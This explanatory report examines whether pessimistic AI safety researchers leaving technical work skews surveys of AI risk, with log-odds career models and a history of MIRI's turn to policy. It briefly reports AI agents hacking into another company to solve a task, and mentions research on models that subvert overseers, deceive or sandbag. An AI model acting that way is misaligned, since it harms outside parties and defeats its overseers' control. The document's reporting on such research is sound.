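# Pessimistic AI safety researchers who leave technical work, and what their leaving does to surveys of AI risk

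## AI risk estimates and the people who give them

AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm, and survey organisers often ask them how likely a catastrophe is. Their answers tend to be gloomier than those of other AI researchers. The usual explanation is that people who already fear AI are the ones who take up the work, so the field's average partly reflects who joined it. Departures might have the opposite effect, because some researchers have stopped doing research after becoming nearly certain that nobody will solve the problem in time. Suppose a hundred people took up the work some years ago, and the ten gloomiest have since left to campaign or to do something unrelated. A survey of the remaining ninety misses those ten and may understate the worry among the original hundred. It is unclear whether this could cancel the overstatement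 that self-selection causes.

The best-documented researchers to leave technical work come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000 that put communications and policy ahead of research in January 2024. Its cofounder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, "rejects a polite percentage" for the risk, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Its president, Nate Soares, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that the most likely outcome is that everyone on the planet dies.

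### What alignment research consists of

Alignment means making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. It is a problem because developers train modern systems by adjusting a very large number of internal settings until the system's behaviour scores well, instead of programming them line by line. They cannot tell from good scores what the system will do in a situation that the training did not cover, or how it will pursue a goal. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes a recent case in which some 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. The people in this report worry about the same kind of failure in much more capable systems.

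*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, the third in a series of annual catalogues, covers dozens of research programmes. Much of the work is close to ordinary product development, with company teams correcting a trained model's answers until it behaves better. Researchers in AI control assume that the model is trying to subvert its overseers, and look for ways to get useful work out of it while preventing sabotage. Interpretability researchers study a network's internal calculations to find out what it represents and whether, for instance, it is lying. Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, deception, and deliberate underperformance on the tests themselves. Others want AI systems to do much of the supervising, for example by having two models argue opposite sides before a judge. Researchers in agent foundations, a theoretical branch that included MIRI's research, look for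 exact mathematical accounts of notions such as agency and goal.

The catalogue excludes policy, strategy and most work on restraining AI capabilities. Under this definition, a researcher who leaves interpretability to study how inspectors could verify a halt to AI training has left the field. The new work is still technical and is usually called technical governance research. The researcher may well have chosen it out of a stronger fear of AI than the one that led them to interpretability.

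### Who does it, and how many

Technical AI safety researchers work in company safety teams, nonprofits, university groups and government institutes. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, from September of that year, appears to be the most recent itemised count. Its figures are in full-time equivalents (two half-time researchers make one). It lists 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. The UK's AI Security Institute has 50, more than any company. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, has 31, and most university groups have from 2 or 3 people to 20. The total is 645 people at 70 organisations, or 620 without the organisations that had closed, which the compiler rounds to 600. A separate list of non-technical organisations, which do governance, policy and advocacy, adds 489.

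The figure of 600 is the correct result of that count, but it is rough. One nonprofit, Apart Research, appears twice in the technical list, once with 10 people and once with 40. Some entries, such as the training programme MATS, exist largely to bring in newcomers. The omissions probably matter more. An academic in technical safety commented that the method finds people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations and misses those who do the same work under another label, and the compiler agreed. The 2025 catalogue of research gives an idea of how many people are missed. It puts the number who correct models' behaviour after initial training, which is only one line of work, at more than 500 "in some sense". Counting all of them as alignment researchers could bring the total near or above a thousand.

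Older and rougher estimates are consistent with the smaller number. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated about 400 people, including those in non-technical work. An earlier estimate by the person who compiled the 2025 count was also 400 for 2022, with 300 in technical work. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed from company staffing that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

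If the 2025 count is right that the number of technical researchers grew from 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025, at least half of the present field joined within those three years, so whatever selects newcomers has strongly influenced the average risk estimate. The count lists MIRI twice, as a technical organisation of 10 people that closed in 2024 and as a non-technical advocacy group of 5 that started in 2024. A survey that invited people only from the technical list would miss the advocacy group.

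### What p(doom) measures

P(doom) informally means a person's estimate of the probability that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) illustrates the range of estimates with the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who says 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero.

A p(doom) estimate is a degree of belief that nobody can check against a record of earlier cases, as an insurer can with house fires. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, told the BBC that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, International Business Times reported. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected in Scripps News that a scientific claim has to be open to disproof. Her objection is a reason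 not to treat p(doom) as a measurement of the risk. Opinion surveys can still use these estimates, since they only need to establish what people believe, but they need all respondents to answer the same question, which often doesn't happen.

Estimates of AI risk are hard to compare partly because they cover different outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "extinction" in its strict biological sense, meaning that no human is left alive, so a catastrophe that kills billions but leaves survivors does not count. Many survey questions combine extinction with "permanent disempowerment", in which people survive but lose control of their future for good. Someone who expects AI systems to take over but leave most people alive will give a low number for extinction and a high one for the combined question.

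The time limit also matters. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, puts extinction at more than 10% within the next decade, according to the L.A. Times. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50% without naming a period, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. Both figures appear in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). The three men can't be ranked by these numbers because they answered different questions. One person's probability of extinction within ten years can't exceed their probability of extinction ever, which can't exceed their probability of extinction or disempowerment ever, but these limits don't apply between different people's estimates.

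Then there is the condition, the "if" in Williams's figure. Take an invented researcher who thinks that disaster is 90% likely if AI development carries on and 10% likely if governments halt it, and who gives a halt even odds. Her overall probability is

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%.

A researcher can truthfully put the risk at 90% or 50%, depending on whether the question assumes that nobody intervenes. Experts' estimates shift in the same way. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 (for example, over a million deaths or losses above $100 billion). Assuming pragmatic mitigations, they gave only five more than a 10% chance.

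A researcher can be very pessimistic about alignment research without having an extreme p(doom). She might leave alignment research because she is almost sure it will fail, yet put her p(doom) at 50% because she hopes for a political halt to AI development. If many of those who leave are like her, their absence removes fewer extreme answers from surveys than one would expect from the way they talk about alignment.

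Even small differences in wording can change survey estimates of AI risk. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues and gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about extinction or disempowerment. Depending on the version, between 41.2% and 51.4% put the chance above 10%. One version had a median answer of 5%, but when the organisers of a public event at Harvard adapted it for their audience, the median was about 50%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap to a combination of a self-selected audience, an added remark in brackets about AI being "unimpeded", answers grouped into ranges, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. These data don't show how much of the gap came from the wording and how much from the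 audience.

### Three ways for an average to move

A group's average belief can change because people join, change their minds, or leave. If eight researchers put p(doom) at 20% and two put it at 90%, their mean is 34%.

Suppose eight researchers put the risk at 20% and two put it at 90%, for a mean of 34%. If two newcomers who both say 50% join the group, the mean rises to about 37%, though nobody has changed their estimate. If instead two of the original eight move from 20% to 50% after reading the evidence, the mean rises to 40%. If instead the two at 90% quit, it falls to 20%, again without anyone changing their estimate. The median, or middle answer, stays at 20% in all of these cases.

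Leaving can also push the mean up. Researchers who conclude that the danger is small have a reason to find other work too, and if two of the researchers at 20% leave, the mean of the remaining eight is 37.5%, up from 34% for all ten. Whether the mean rises or falls depends on whether optimists or pessimists leave at the higher rate. Two surveys taken years apart cannot show which group did unless the organisers track the same people, including those who quit.

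### The argument that the leavers cancel the bias

Set out in steps, the argument has four premises:

1. People who already think AI risk is high are likelier to become AI safety researchers, and this raises the estimates that surveys of the field produce.
2. The most pessimistic researchers are likelier than the others to leave.
3. Those who leave drop out of the surveys.
4. The leavers are numerous enough, and extreme enough, to offset the effect of who joined.

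If all four hold, a survey of current researchers is about right because two errors of similar size cancel out. The first three alone would show only that departures lower the survey's average by some amount.

Whether a survey's risk estimate is about right depends on whose opinion it is meant to represent. A survey of current technical researchers isn't missing the people who left, because they no longer belong to that group. They are missing only if the survey is meant to represent a wider group, such as everyone who has studied alignment closely. People usually use these surveys this way, citing safety researchers as the ones who have looked hardest at the problem.

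Evidence that selection raises the estimates is hard to separate from evidence of learning. Field asked 111 AI experts whether catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5. Academics averaged 3.27, industry staff 3.57, and the roughly ten safety researchers 1.57. Worried people may have become safety researchers, or safety researchers may have become worried by studying the subject. Field's finding that the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with the subject's basic ideas supports the second explanation, but both are probably true to some degree. The more of the gap that comes from learning, the less upward bias there is to offset the departure of pessimists, and the more likely it is that the surveys' risk estimates are too low.

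The claim that pessimists leave technical work more often than optimists is about rates. Even a long list of pessimists who quit is weak evidence for it without counts of the pessimists who stayed and the optimists who left. Whether surveys miss the people who leave depends on the sampling frame, the rule that decides who is invited. A frame that includes advocacy groups could still reach someone who left a laboratory to campaign.

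Suppose ten researchers give a mean estimate of 34%, with two of them at 90%, and that equally well-informed people who were not drawn to the field by prior worry would average 20%. Selection has then raised the mean by 14 points. If one of the two at 90% leaves, the mean drops to about 28%, which is still too high. If both leave, it drops to 20%, but that requires a fifth of the group to leave, all of them at 90%.

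## What the most pessimistic researchers are pessimistic about

People who call an alignment researcher a pessimist may have any of four beliefs in mind. She may think:

1. that AI will probably cause a disaster;
2. that nobody will solve alignment in time, meaning before companies can build AI far more capable than people;
3. that her own research adds little to the chance of a good outcome;
4. that she would add more by doing something else.

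These beliefs often go together, but a person can hold any one of them without the other three. An engineer might expect researchers to find a good way of aligning AI in time, but also expect a company in a hurry to leave it out because it costs too much. She thinks disaster is likely, but she also thinks her own job, making the method cheaper, is the most useful thing she could do. Her colleague doubts that anyone will align very capable AI in time, but he isn't expecting a disaster, because he thinks monitoring will stop misaligned systems before they do much harm. His research makes them easier to monitor, and he knows of no better use for his time.

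A doctoral student is relaxed about AI and alignment, but three larger teams keep publishing her results before she does. She concludes that her research adds almost nothing, and she can't think of other work she would do better. Another researcher, who used to draft laws for a parliament, puts p(doom) at 5%, thinks the field is doing well and is proud of his papers, but he believes he would do twice as much good by writing rules for testing AI models. He is the only one of the four who would help more by changing jobs, even though he isn't especially worried about AI.

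A researcher can be pessimistic about current alignment work and still think the problem can be solved. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Aschenbrenner (2023) argued that alignment was not on track because current methods rely on human supervision, and people won't be able to supervise models that are better than they are. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) He was still optimistic because he saw alignment as a solvable machine learning problem on which researchers could do real experiments as models improved. He concluded that the field needed far more effort, which is closer to a reason to join it than to leave.

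### When a high p(doom) is a reason to leave

Whether a researcher who becomes nearly certain of disaster should stop doing research depends on what she would do instead. Comparing her options requires a measure of contributions that works for both optimists and pessimists. Percentage points don't work well, because a project that would raise humanity's chance of survival from 50% to 60% can't add ten points to a 95% chance. Yudkowsky suggested in 2022 that people measure their contributions in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that humanity survives to the probability that it doesn't.

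Let s be the probability of survival, where "survival" means avoiding whatever p(doom) covers, so that s = 1 − p(doom). The log odds are

L = ln(s / (1 − s)),

and solving for s gives s = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)). The slope of this curve is s(1 − s). An activity that adds a small amount d to the log odds therefore raises the probability of survival by about

s(1 − s) × d.

Effort plausibly adds log odds of success in roughly equal steps. Suppose that alignment succeeds if the quality of the research passes some unknown threshold. If people's uncertainty about the threshold follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly fat tails, each extra unit of quality adds the same log odds wherever the curve is centred. Two people who disagree about how far away the solution is can then agree on how much a particular result has helped.

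Suppose that a year of research adds 0.02 to the log odds of survival and a year of campaigning adds 0.04. (Both figures are invented, and much too large for most individuals.) For a researcher who puts survival at 50%, s(1 − s) is 0.25, so research adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of survival and campaigning adds 1. For one who puts survival at 1%, s(1 − s) is 0.0099, and the gains are about 0.02 and 0.04 points. Campaigning is twice as good in both cases, because s(1 − s) multiplies both log-odds figures. A rise in a researcher's p(doom) from 50% to 99% therefore gives her no reason to switch, and if she ought to be campaigning at 99%, she ought to have been campaigning at 50%.

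The rise does matter when she compares either activity with the rest of her life. Suppose she would turn down a better-paid, less stressful job only for work that adds at least 0.1 percentage points to humanity's chances of survival. At 50% survival, research and campaigning each add well over that amount. At 1%, both gains are about 25 times smaller and fall below it, so she takes the other job. A high p(doom) can therefore be a reason for withdrawal, which means stopping all work on AI risk because one thinks it is futile.

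By the same formula, someone who puts survival at 99% also gains only 0.02 points from a year of research, and has as much reason as the pessimist to do something else. The product s(1 − s) is largest at 50%. This fits Karnofsky's *Success without dignity* (2023), which places the world in the zone where things could go many different ways and "marginal effort is most valuable".

How much the shrinkage matters depends on how she weighs strangers' lives against her own. With eight billion people alive, 0.02 percentage points is 1.6 million lives in expectation, and a contribution a thousand times smaller is still 1,600. Someone who counts every life equally would probably carry on. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, gives another reason pessimism can weaken the case for this kind of work. Much of the case rests on the enormous future humanity would have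 if it survived. Someone who thinks the risk is high this century and will stay high should expect that future to be short even if humanity gets through this century. Thorstad found that pessimism tends to weaken the argument for reducing the risk across a range of models. A pessimist can avoid this conclusion if she thinks the danger is temporary, as many people who worry about AI do.

### Where effort does not add a fixed amount

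The conclusion that p(doom) doesn't determine whether research or campaigning is the better choice holds only if each activity shifts the log odds of doom by a fixed amount, whatever else happens. This condition often fails, most obviously when one activity is useless without the other.

Suppose that without a halt to AI development humanity has a 1% chance of survival, and alignment research can't improve it because there is too little time. With a halt the chance is higher, and research helps. Suppose also that a year of research adds 0.04 to the log odds of survival if there is a halt, and a year of campaigning adds 0.04 to the log odds of getting a halt. The three invented researchers below accept all of this and differ only in their other estimates. The last two columns give the gains in the chance of survival, in percentage points.

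| Researcher | Chance of a halt | Survival if there is a halt | p(doom) | Gain from research | Gain from campaigning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts neither | 50% | 40% | 79.5% | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Doubts the halt | 2% | 40% | 98.2% | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Doubts the research | 50% | 4% | 97.5% | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The researcher who doubts neither the halt nor the research should stay in research, by a small margin. The one who thinks a halt is very unlikely should campaign for one, because research only helps in the 2% of cases where a halt happens. The one who thinks research would probably fail even with a halt should do research, because a halt only raises the chance of survival from 1% to 4%, and research can still improve on the 4%. These two pessimists have nearly the same p(doom) but should do opposite things, so what someone should work on depends on which step she expects to fail, not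 just on her p(doom).

The numbers also depend heavily on the assumption that the two kinds of work add equal steps. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued in November 2022 that the steps were unequal for most alignment researchers. They recommended that 40 to 60% of alignment researchers work on "buying time", up from the roughly 20% they thought already did. They defined buying time as anything that delays dangerous AI or makes AI companies more careful, including some technical work, such as tests that could persuade a company not to release a model.

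Their main argument was that delaying powerful AI gives every alignment researcher more time. With 300 technical researchers, the estimate for that year, a one-day delay would add 300 working days, more than one person works in a year. They also thought the best researchers were perhaps 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median, so a median researcher who delays AI gives those people more time. An extra year just before powerful AI arrives would be worth the most, since the field would be larger by then and could study systems close to the dangerous ones.

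On this argument, delay and research are complements, because an extra year is useless if nobody uses it. Larsen and his co-authors therefore wanted people with promising research ideas to keep working on them. A researcher who left on their advice would be doing so because she doubted that research was her comparative advantage, and she might still think highly of the field's best work. They did assume that alignment was hard and that AGI would probably arrive within 5 to 15 years. They also acknowledged that if only the most careful companies slow down, a less careful one may reach AGI first, which Larsen considered the strongest argument against the proposal.

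*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, one of the replies to Yudkowsky, makes a similar argument. Any plan that succeeds will probably need several things to go right, so it is reasonable to work on one of them even if the others are unlikely to come together in time. The table lists this as a reason for some people to do research before any halt, although the argument doesn't specify how many.

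Thresholds cause a different problem. If a treaty needs ten signatories, a little more campaigning could be worth an enormous amount when it has nine, but may achieve nothing that year when it has two. A campaigner who knows roughly where the threshold is shouldn't assume that her effort adds a steady 0.04. If she has no idea how much pressure the politicians need, averaging over the possibilities smooths out the sudden step, and the fixed amount becomes a fair approximation again.

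Crowding also affects how much one more researcher adds to a field. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* objected to dividing the field's total effect by its headcount, because a field of 500 people probably has much more than half the chance of success of a field of 1,000. The commenter preferred to assume that each doubling of the total effort so far cuts the risk by a fixed percentage, at least over some range. Under that assumption, one more year of work adds about six times as much to a cause that has had 100 person-years as to one that has had 600, if a doubling is equally valuable in both. A researcher could leave a crowded field for a less crowded one for this reason without being pessimistic about either.

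Finally, effort can do harm. A clumsy campaign might make politicians less willing to listen, and Larsen and his colleagues thought that both research and time-buying could do net harm. Log odds are a good unit for effort but a poor goal when results are uncertain. Compare a project that would certainly bring survival to 0.5% with one that has an equal chance of bringing it to 0.1% or 1%. The risky project is better, since its average is 0.55%. But its average log odds correspond to a survival probability of only about 0.32%, so someone maximising expected log odds would choose the safe one. To compare uncertain projects, one has to convert the log odds back into probabilities before averaging.

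### Short timelines as a separate reason

A researcher may also leave because she expects powerful AI soon, however dangerous she thinks it will be. Suppose her theoretical programme needs fifteen years, and she thinks there is a 20% chance that powerful AI is further away than that. The programme then has at most a 20% chance of finishing in time. If she lowers that estimate to 5% after seeing a new AI model, the programme loses three quarters of its value and a six-month project loses almost nothing, even if her p(doom) stays the same.

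Hiring more people may not help, because some research steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Toby Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project in 2014, called this serial depth and listed it as one reason the value of work on existential risk depends on when people do it. Serial depth affects agent foundations more than, say, the testing of current models, so a change in timelines can push theorists out of research while other alignment researchers stay.

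Short timelines count against slow political work as well. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives the example of supporting candidates for state or junior national office, which makes more sense if powerful AI is ten or twenty years away, because the candidates need time to rise to more powerful positions. The same applies to outreach to students. A theorist who expects powerful AI within two years has a reason to prefer quick work, whether that is an emergency campaign or an experiment on an existing model. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can do useful work immediately should concentrate on short timelines, because there would be no time to train replacements. For an experienced alignment researcher, this is an argument for staying in technical work, especially if she would need a year to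 become good at politics.

In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nesov (2025) argues that slow research keeps its value even if AI timelines are probably short. If AI systems start doing alignment research, people will have to tell them which directions to pursue, and people can only do this well for directions they already partly understand. An unfinished theory can still guide an AI that finishes it, so agent foundations could be worth pursuing even if human researchers alone would need decades to make it useful in practice.

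One commenter replying to Nesov agreed that a half-finished theory is better than nothing but guessed that short timelines still cut the value of slow research by a factor of about 10, because it takes time from work on existing systems or policy. They also worried that a mistaken theory could send the AI researchers in the wrong direction. Another pointed out that AI companies will decide what their AI researchers work on, so a theory the companies don't respect may never get any computing time. Others answered that outsiders can use the published models themselves, as they do now. The idea also requires an AI that is good enough to finish the theory and honest enough to trust with it before anyone has solved alignment, which people who think alignment is nearly hopeless tend to doubt. The factor of 10 is only a guess, but some loss seems hard to avoid, and whether it is large enough to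 justify leaving depends on how good the alternatives are.

Yudkowsky and Soares take a more radical view of the timing. They think humanity shouldn't attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence. People should first make themselves smarter, for example through uploading (running a copy of a human mind on a computer), and the smarter people should then work out alignment. Someone who believes this can regard the problem as solvable and still see little point in working on it now. Uploading appears to be decades away, so if dangerous AI is only a few years off, the plan can't work without a long halt. A researcher who accepts this view would have reason to leave alignment research, either to campaign for the halt or to work on enhancement in another technical field.

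### Pessimistic exit

A researcher makes a pessimistic exit when she leaves technical alignment research because she believes it has almost no chance of solving the problem in time, and would have stayed if she had thought it had a reasonable chance.

The former parliamentary drafter does not meet the first condition, because he thinks alignment is going well and only wants to do something more useful. A researcher who has given up hope but leaves because her grant ran out does not meet the second. A researcher who drops a fifteen-year theory project for quick experiments on current models hasn't left alignment research, however short her timelines are. If she concludes that no alignment work can finish in time, and moves to technical governance research for that reason, she meets both conditions, whatever her p(doom).

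Researchers' pessimism is easier to establish than whether it caused them to leave. Researchers often publish their views on alignment's prospects, but people usually change jobs for several reasons. Someone who publishes a gloomy essay shortly before resigning might have left anyway.

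## MIRI's move from alignment research to communications and policy

MIRI's motives are easier to trace than those of most researchers who leave, because its leaders explained almost every step in writing. MIRI had also changed course before. Yudkowsky founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, which they assumed would be more moral than people because it was more intelligent. He concluded that this was a mistake, and from about 2003 MIRI worked on making such an AI safe. In 2013 it made agent foundations its main work.

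### A research programme that "largely failed"

In 2017 MIRI started a set of projects that involved much more programming. Its researchers wanted an alternative to gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting an AI's internal settings, that would let people see how a system reasons. They kept most of their results secret, partly because they feared that others would use them to build more powerful AI.

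In December 2019 MIRI described its progress as steady and its concrete results as disappointing. A year later Soares, then the executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the projects had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep them as their main work. He couldn't tell whether the researchers had carried out the idea badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. Speed was part of the trouble because Soares thought alignment work had to finish before the first AGI, so a team making slow progress would do better to switch to a project that might finish in time.

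He and many others at MIRI still had some hope in the theory, but rescuing it would take time away from finding something better. Some staff left because the new direction didn't suit their skills, some tried to save the 2017 projects, and others began new experiments. Several years later, an employee speaking personally called a speculative research push from around this time the right bet, though it had produced essentially nothing.

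MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced a search for new approaches with better odds of solving alignment. MIRI was considering housing researchers with very different approaches, exploring for a while before committing to a single new approach, or carrying ideas from the 2017 projects into later work. None of these plans involved campaigning. MIRI's leaders were looking for new research because they were pessimistic about nearly all existing alignment research. Their own project had failed, and this hadn't improved their low opinion of most proposals from elsewhere.

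### Two years without a main project

In 2021 and 2022 MIRI supported agent foundations and what remained of the 2017 projects on a smaller scale, explored other ideas, and debated AI risk with researchers who disagreed with it. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. He put this more starkly in his 2022 post "Death with Dignity". By then he and Soares had stopped concentrating on alignment research. According to a colleague's account, they thought AGI would arrive too soon for any of MIRI's projects to matter at the pace they were progressing.

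The same colleague still thought that trying to solve alignment directly was the most useful thing the world could do, even if it was no longer what Yudkowsky and Soares did best. He wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of approaches, so that much of the field could move to whichever one worked. He also complained that nearly everyone working full-time on the problem made unrealistically optimistic assumptions, for example that the first powerful systems would be safe by default. MIRI intended to make sure that anyone with even a slightly promising idea got funding, from MIRI or someone else.

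In this period, MIRI's leaders had left research but were advising other people to enter it. They had no campaign to offer instead. Until 2023, MIRI had much more hope in a solution that depended on alignment, because an international ban on dangerous AI seemed very hard to achieve.

### The change of priorities in 2023

Events in 2023 changed MIRI's views on both research and politics. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some MIRI staff had expected, which made them think companies could build dangerous AI with few or no new inventions. That autumn, MIRI polled most of its researchers about when AGI would arrive. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6. Most answered less than ten years, but one answered 52, which raised the mean. MIRI didn't publish the number of respondents, so readers can't calculate the mean without the outlier.

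Meanwhile, the public reaction to warnings about AI was better than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky gave an interview to the podcast Bankless in February, and in March he called in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. The article was the most viewed on TIME's website for a week, and a reporter raised the subject at a White House briefing. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI scientist, spoke publicly about the danger. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

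In October Malo Bourgon, who had run MIRI's operations, became chief executive. Soares became president and Yudkowsky chair of the board. MIRI said the new roles partly reflected how the three already divided the work, since Soares had long concentrated on strategy and research. In the same announcement MIRI said its focus had shifted towards broad public communication, so that shift was under way before the formal strategy appeared. In December Bourgon attended a US Senate forum on AI risk, which the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the participants for their p(doom).

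Bourgon published MIRI's new strategy, which had three objectives, in January 2024. The first was policy work to make an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI more likely. The second was communications, explaining MIRI's view of the danger to a broad audience, mainly to support the policy work. The third was research, which included both alignment and work that would help the other two objectives. If governments weren't ready for a moratorium, MIRI would ask them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later.

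Bourgon thought MIRI's policy efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan MIRI knew of was even less likely to.

### Less hope in research, more hope in politics

MIRI said it made the change because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the moderate success of its communications had given it more hope of persuading people. Harlan Stewart, who had recently joined its communications team, repeated both reasons in the newsletter that MIRI revived in April 2024 after a gap of almost two years. He added that hope for agreements between governments had risen only relatively speaking.

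The loss of hope in research came first, and for about two years it didn't lead to campaigning. Soares may have been very worried even earlier. IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026) quotes him as saying he hadn't paid into his retirement account for a decade, which would date his decision to about 2016, before the big research push began. This is weak evidence, since he opened the account while working at Google and leaving would have ended his contributions anyway. But the documents of 2020 and 2021 are enough to show that people could be very pessimistic about alignment and still look for more alignment research to do.

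MIRI's overall pessimism also appears to have fallen slightly as it changed strategy. Bourgon wrote that the situation looked bleak, but a little less so than a year earlier, and attributed the improvement to the public conversation about AI. A rise in p(doom) therefore doesn't seem to explain MIRI's turn to politics.

More hope in politics could have changed MIRI's priorities by making a halt seem likelier or by making MIRI's own campaigning seem more effective. In the previous section's invented example, a pessimist who gave a halt a 2% chance gained 0.02 percentage points from a year of research and 0.03 from a year of campaigning. If she raised that estimate to 10%, both gains would grow almost fivefold, to about 0.10 and 0.14 points, and campaigning's proportional lead would shrink slightly. Because a likelier halt makes research more valuable too, she would have a stronger reason to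 switch if she learned that a year of campaigning moved the odds of a halt more than she had thought.

MIRI's evidence was largely about what its own campaigning could achieve. Yudkowsky had given an interview, written an article and later given a TED talk, and more people had listened than MIRI expected. But the statements by Hinton, Bengio and the company heads made the world look readier for a halt whether or not MIRI campaigned. They may also have made campaigning easier by getting the attention of politicians who would have ignored MIRI on its own.

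MIRI seems to have ended its old programme because it lost hope in research, and to have chosen the replacement because it gained hope in communication. If the public had ignored Yudkowsky in 2023, MIRI would probably have gone on as in 2021 and 2022, with a small research portfolio and no main project. If its 2017 projects had been going well, it might have given interviews but kept most of its researchers on the projects. The two causes can't be separated more cleanly, because GPT-4 lowered hopes for research in the same month that the TIME article raised hopes for politics.

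Yudkowsky and Soares both made pessimistic exits as defined earlier. They stopped technical research because they thought the available approaches couldn't succeed in time, and their long search for a better research plan suggests they would have stayed if they had found one. They left between late 2020 and 2022, before MIRI's January 2024 announcement of what it would do as an organisation.

### Campaigning for a shutdown

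In May 2024, Gretta Duleba, whom MIRI hired to run its communications, published the detailed plan, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024). The objective was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI, the most capable models, worldwide. MIRI believed that nothing less would stop misaligned AI from destroying humanity. The message was much blunter than January's, which had listed research among the objectives and treated an off switch as the best policy if a moratorium was out of reach.

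Duleba argued for bluntness because politicians build coalitions by compromise, and she feared that ordinary bargaining would leave any law meant to prevent extinction too weak to do so. She thought politicians would pass and enforce strong laws only if they understood that misaligned AI would kill everyone, including their own children. The off switch was a smaller, interim request.

MIRI's main audience was therefore policymakers and their staff. It also wanted to reach their advisers, especially those with a national security background. The general public mattered too, because elected politicians want to please voters. Duleba would have liked to convince most recognised AI experts, but she did not expect to and didn't think MIRI had to. She still wanted to reach deeply technical people, whom she considered MIRI's strongest advocates and the hardest for opponents to win over.

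MIRI set up its technical governance team in the same period. In April 2024 the team consisted of Lisa Thiergart, who managed research at MIRI, and Peter Barnett, and it planned to grow to five to eight people by the end of the year. The team looked for weaknesses in AI companies' own safety policies, answered governments' requests for comments, and advised policymakers. Its later work dealt more directly with a halt, including whether inspectors could monitor the computing power that companies use for frontier AI. The team took part in the working groups for the European Union's code of practice on AI, and one of its researchers, Aaron Scher, spoke about verification to the United Nations secretary-general's scientific advisers.

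At the end of 2024, MIRI said that alignment research, including its own, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. It now considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended frontier AI research. It had reserves of $16 million, enough for about two years, but didn't know whether the donors who had funded alignment research would fund campaigning.

The largest project was a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that everyone on Earth will die if anyone uses anything like present methods to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. It became a New York Times bestseller, and its endorsers included Bengio, the economist Ben Bernanke, the actress Whoopi Goldberg and the political strategist Steve Bannon. MIRI published a draft treaty alongside the book and later a fuller draft of an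 international agreement. The book cost far more to produce and promote than it earned, which MIRI accepted because it wanted to raise an alarm.

That December MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. It sought $6 million, including $1.6 million from a matching grant, and set a further target of $10 million. Its median budget for 2026 was about $8 million, with $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research and the rest for operations. The research budget also covered most of MIRI's governance work, so alignment research accounted for less than 30% of planned spending and probably much less. MIRI said it still supported a small amount of in-house alignment work.

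MIRI's position had changed little by late 2026. *The Problem* (2024), the full statement of its case, gives its research scientists' view that smarter-than-human AI would cause an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone developed it this decade. In an interview published in October 2026, Soares put the probability that AI will cause human extinction within ten years above 50%, IBTimes UK reported. He wanted governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI and researchers to work on specialised systems, such as those for cancer research and safer self-driving cars. He also said that he didn't think catastrophe was inevitable and was doing all he could to stop it, so in the terms used here he has left technical research without withdrawing.

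### What happened to the researchers

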